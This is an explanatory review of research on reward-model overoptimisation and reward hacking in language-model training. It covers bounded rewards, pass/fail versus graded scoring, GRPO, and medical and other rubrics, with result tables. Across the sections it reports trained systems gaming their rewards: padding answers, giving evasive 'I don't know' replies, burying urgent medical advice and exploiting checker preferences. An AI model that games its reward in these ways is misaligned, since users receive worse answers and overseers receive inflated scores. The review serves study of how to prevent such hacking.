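Many developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score, which can be any number. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training pushes this score up. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised language models to score highly on these smaller models.

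The large model's score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. When the system simply picked the best of n answers, the true gain closely followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model and d measures how far the system's answers have moved from where they started (the square root of a quantity called KL divergence). The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve. Larger reward models and more data gave better results. As Gao and colleagues note, independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused the fall, so the errors must have been of another kind, such as the heavy-tailed ones in the previous section.

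Later work finds the same pattern. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a rise and fall even in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained systems for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score rose throughout, but performance on external tests eventually declined.

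### Bounded scores

One response is to limit how much a very high score can earn. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the learned score r with

1/(1 + e^−(r − r₀)),

where r₀ is the score of an answer from the model before reinforcement learning. This reward stays between 0 and 1. Improving on the earlier answer by one point raises it from 0.50 to 0.73, but going from four points better to five raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99. This flattens the reward at the top without merging answers into categories.

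Fu and colleagues compared several such methods on a small language model, Gemma2-2B. They used another model to judge how often the trained system's answers were better than its answers before reinforcement learning, adjusting for length.

| Reward | Win rate | Average length of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50% | 899 |
| Learned score, unchanged | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped at one standard deviation from the mean | 0% | 3,096 |
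| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67% | 1,159 |
| The formula above | 71% | 1,207 |

Clipping gives every score above a ceiling the same reward, so it is the method closest to merging categories. It failed completely, possibly because the ceiling depended on the average score and so rose during training. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling reduced the decline.

Bounding mainly made training more stable. Fu and colleagues report that their formula had only a limited effect on the best result reached during training. It helped less with a training method that doesn't use a separate model to predict future rewards, and one of the four language models they tested didn't collapse even with the unchanged score.

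### Pass/fail rewards

For many problems in mathematics and programming, a computer can check an answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. Baldo and colleagues observe that developers have moved towards these rewards because training can run much longer before it goes wrong.

Developers often penalise a system for moving away from its starting behaviour. If β is the strength of this penalty, ideal training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. When β is 0.1, a learned score that is too high by 1 makes an answer about 22,000 times as likely, relative to the others, as it should be. Pass/fail rewards give every accepted answer the same multiplier, so as the penalty weakens, the ideal result approaches a random choice among the accepted answers, which is a form of quantilisation.

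Real training can differ greatly from this ideal. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes experiments with a checker that accepted some wrong answers. During training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. In the ideal case, the ratio of right to wrong among the accepted answers to each question would have stayed the same, so correctness could not have fallen. These were short training runs on a model that already gave many wrong answers the checker would accept, so they show that pass/fail rewards can fail badly but not that they usually do.

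Pass/fail rewards did better than graded ones in a study of false statements by language models. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave an answer a reward of 1 if a checking model found no contradiction between it and relevant web pages, and 0 otherwise. They compared this with VeriScore, a graded reward based on the share of an answer's claims that the pages support. The table gives results for the larger of their two models, including its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

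| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Graded reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Pass/fail reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Training on the graded reward led the model to add true but irrelevant facts and to replace useful details with obvious truths. The model trained on the pass/fail reward mostly left out doubtful claims. In biographies, it made 13.6 claims per answer instead of 30, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

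The gains on short questions came partly from the pass/fail reward accepting "I don't know" as a pass. The trained model gave such answers to 55 per cent of questions in one test. This reward was hackable too. When Chen and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the system produced very short answers with few errors and little information.

### The weak signal from pass/fail scoring

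A system learns nothing from pass/fail scores if all its attempts at a question get the same score. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to one question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If all the answers pass or all fail, the differences are zero and the system doesn't change.

If each of eight independent answers passes with probability p, the chance of this is

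p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

When p is 0.5, this happens less than 1 per cent of the time. When p is 0.05, it happens 66 per cent of the time, so most attempts at hard questions are wasted. Partial credit avoids this by scoring a near miss higher than a hopeless attempt.

*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) compares a pass/fail reward with one that also gives 0.5 to repairs that run but don't fully solve the problem. Without the 0.5 level, the share of repairs that compiled fell from 88 to 84 per cent, and the share of individual edits that worked from 79 to 72 per cent. The share of fully correct repairs was 47.5 per cent, compared with 48 per cent at an earlier stage of training, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

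Partial credit can also hide a drop in accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search system trained on F1, a score that gives credit for answers that partly match the right one. The system's reward held steady at 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The book advises using graded rewards only if earning more requires getting closer to a correct answer at every point on the scale.

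GRPO also magnifies small differences in score. If eight equally good answers get scores between 0.50 and 0.52 because of noise, dividing by the standard deviation gives these differences as much influence on training as differences between 0 and 1. A pass/fail reward would usually give all eight answers the same score, so the noise would have no effect.

### Rubrics and the best answers

For open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, developers often use a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. A grading model checks the answer against each one, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met, so a long list gives a fine scale of rewards.

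Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that the reward scale needs to make its finest distinctions among the best answers. If β is 0.1 and the rewards of the starting model's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, an ideally trained model would draw 63 per cent of its answers from the top tenth. Misranking poor answers therefore matters little, but failing to tell excellent answers from very good ones can cause over-optimisation.

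To test this, they gave a model pairs of answers and asked it to add or refine rubric criteria that would distinguish them. Some pairs were "good" answers from a weaker model, and others were "great" answers from stronger models. They then trained a system on each rubric and measured how often its answers beat those of a fixed competitor.

| Rubric | Health win rate | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|
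| Original | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four varied great pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% |

In longer training, performance under the original rubrics peaked early and then fell quickly, while under the most refined rubrics it did not decline until late in training. The comparison between one good pair and one great pair suggests that adding detail helps more when it is added at the right point on the scale.

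The same model wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which may have favoured the refined rubrics. However, scores on a separate health test with criteria from medical experts also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35. Zhang and colleagues also report that when the rubrics were used to compare high-quality answers, refinement raised their accuracy from 40 per cent to as much as 49 per cent. They counted every tie as an error, so part of this gain may come from fewer ties.

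### When criteria offset each other

Longer lists of criteria can also give a high score to an answer that fails the most important one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies medical rubrics that add up points for separate criteria. Suppose a rubric gives equal points for telling a patient to go to hospital and for each of nine minor pieces of advice. An answer with all the minor advice but no mention of hospital scores 0.9, while one that only tells the patient to go to hospital scores 0.1.

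Training on such a rubric raised a small model's score on detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on other criteria, which doctors had written to test whether answers were appropriate, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long and often buried urgent advice. Two judging models given no rubric also chose the untrained model's medical answers, in 66 and 94 per cent of comparisons, but in creative writing both almost always chose the trained model's.

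Tests before training had already revealed the weakness. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised an answer's reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer changed its reward by about 1 point.

### Separating granularity from better checking

Many comparisons between coarse and fine rewards also change what is checked. Chen and colleagues check the whole answer for contradictions when the reward is pass/fail, but check separate claims for support when it is graded. The difference in results could come from how finely the reward is graded or from what is checked.

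They ran two further tests to find out whether coarseness itself helped. In one, the same checking model rated answers from 0 to 10 instead of passing or failing them. The trained system exploited the checker's preference for certain styles of answer, which suggests that coarseness did help. In the other, they turned VeriScore into a pass/fail reward by accepting any answer that scored at least 0.5. The model still became less helpful, so coarseness alone was not enough. But this test used a much more lenient standard than the original pass/fail reward, which rejected an answer for a single contradiction.

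*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests granularity more cleanly. It keeps the wording of every criterion but sorts the criteria into a few groups, and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all its criteria. This coarser reward recovered about a third of the loss in appropriateness, while shortening answers by 42 per cent recovered almost none. The full method, which also rewrites each group and withholds credit for specified failures, scored 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on the detailed criteria. It did better than adding up points on both measures, but its answers were still much less appropriate than the untrained model's.

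Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead kept the rubrics and changed the checker. At regular intervals during training, they measured how many of the criteria that the checker had newly accepted were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models.

| Checker | Wrongly accepted, medicine | Wrongly accepted, science |
|---|---|---|
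| Weaker | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Better checking made a large difference when the rubrics were equally fine. On a separate medical test, the system trained with the weaker checker peaked and then lost a quarter of its gains, while the one trained with the stronger checker was still improving when training ended.

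In about a third of the cases the checker wrongly accepted, the criterion had several required parts and the answer lacked one of them. Merging criteria creates more of these multi-part criteria, so a weak checker could undo much of the benefit.

Even the stronger checker could not make up for what the rubrics left out. Rubric-based judges rated the trained system above the original model, but judges without a rubric rated it lower. Its answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. One remedy is to add criteria during training. Baldo and colleagues used a language model to look for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour and write penalties for them. This let training continue for longer and improved results on external tests. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) cites another method, RIFL, which adds a fixed set of penalties for known failures. Both methods make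 the reward more detailed to reduce hacking, but they can penalise only behaviour that a person or model has already noticed.
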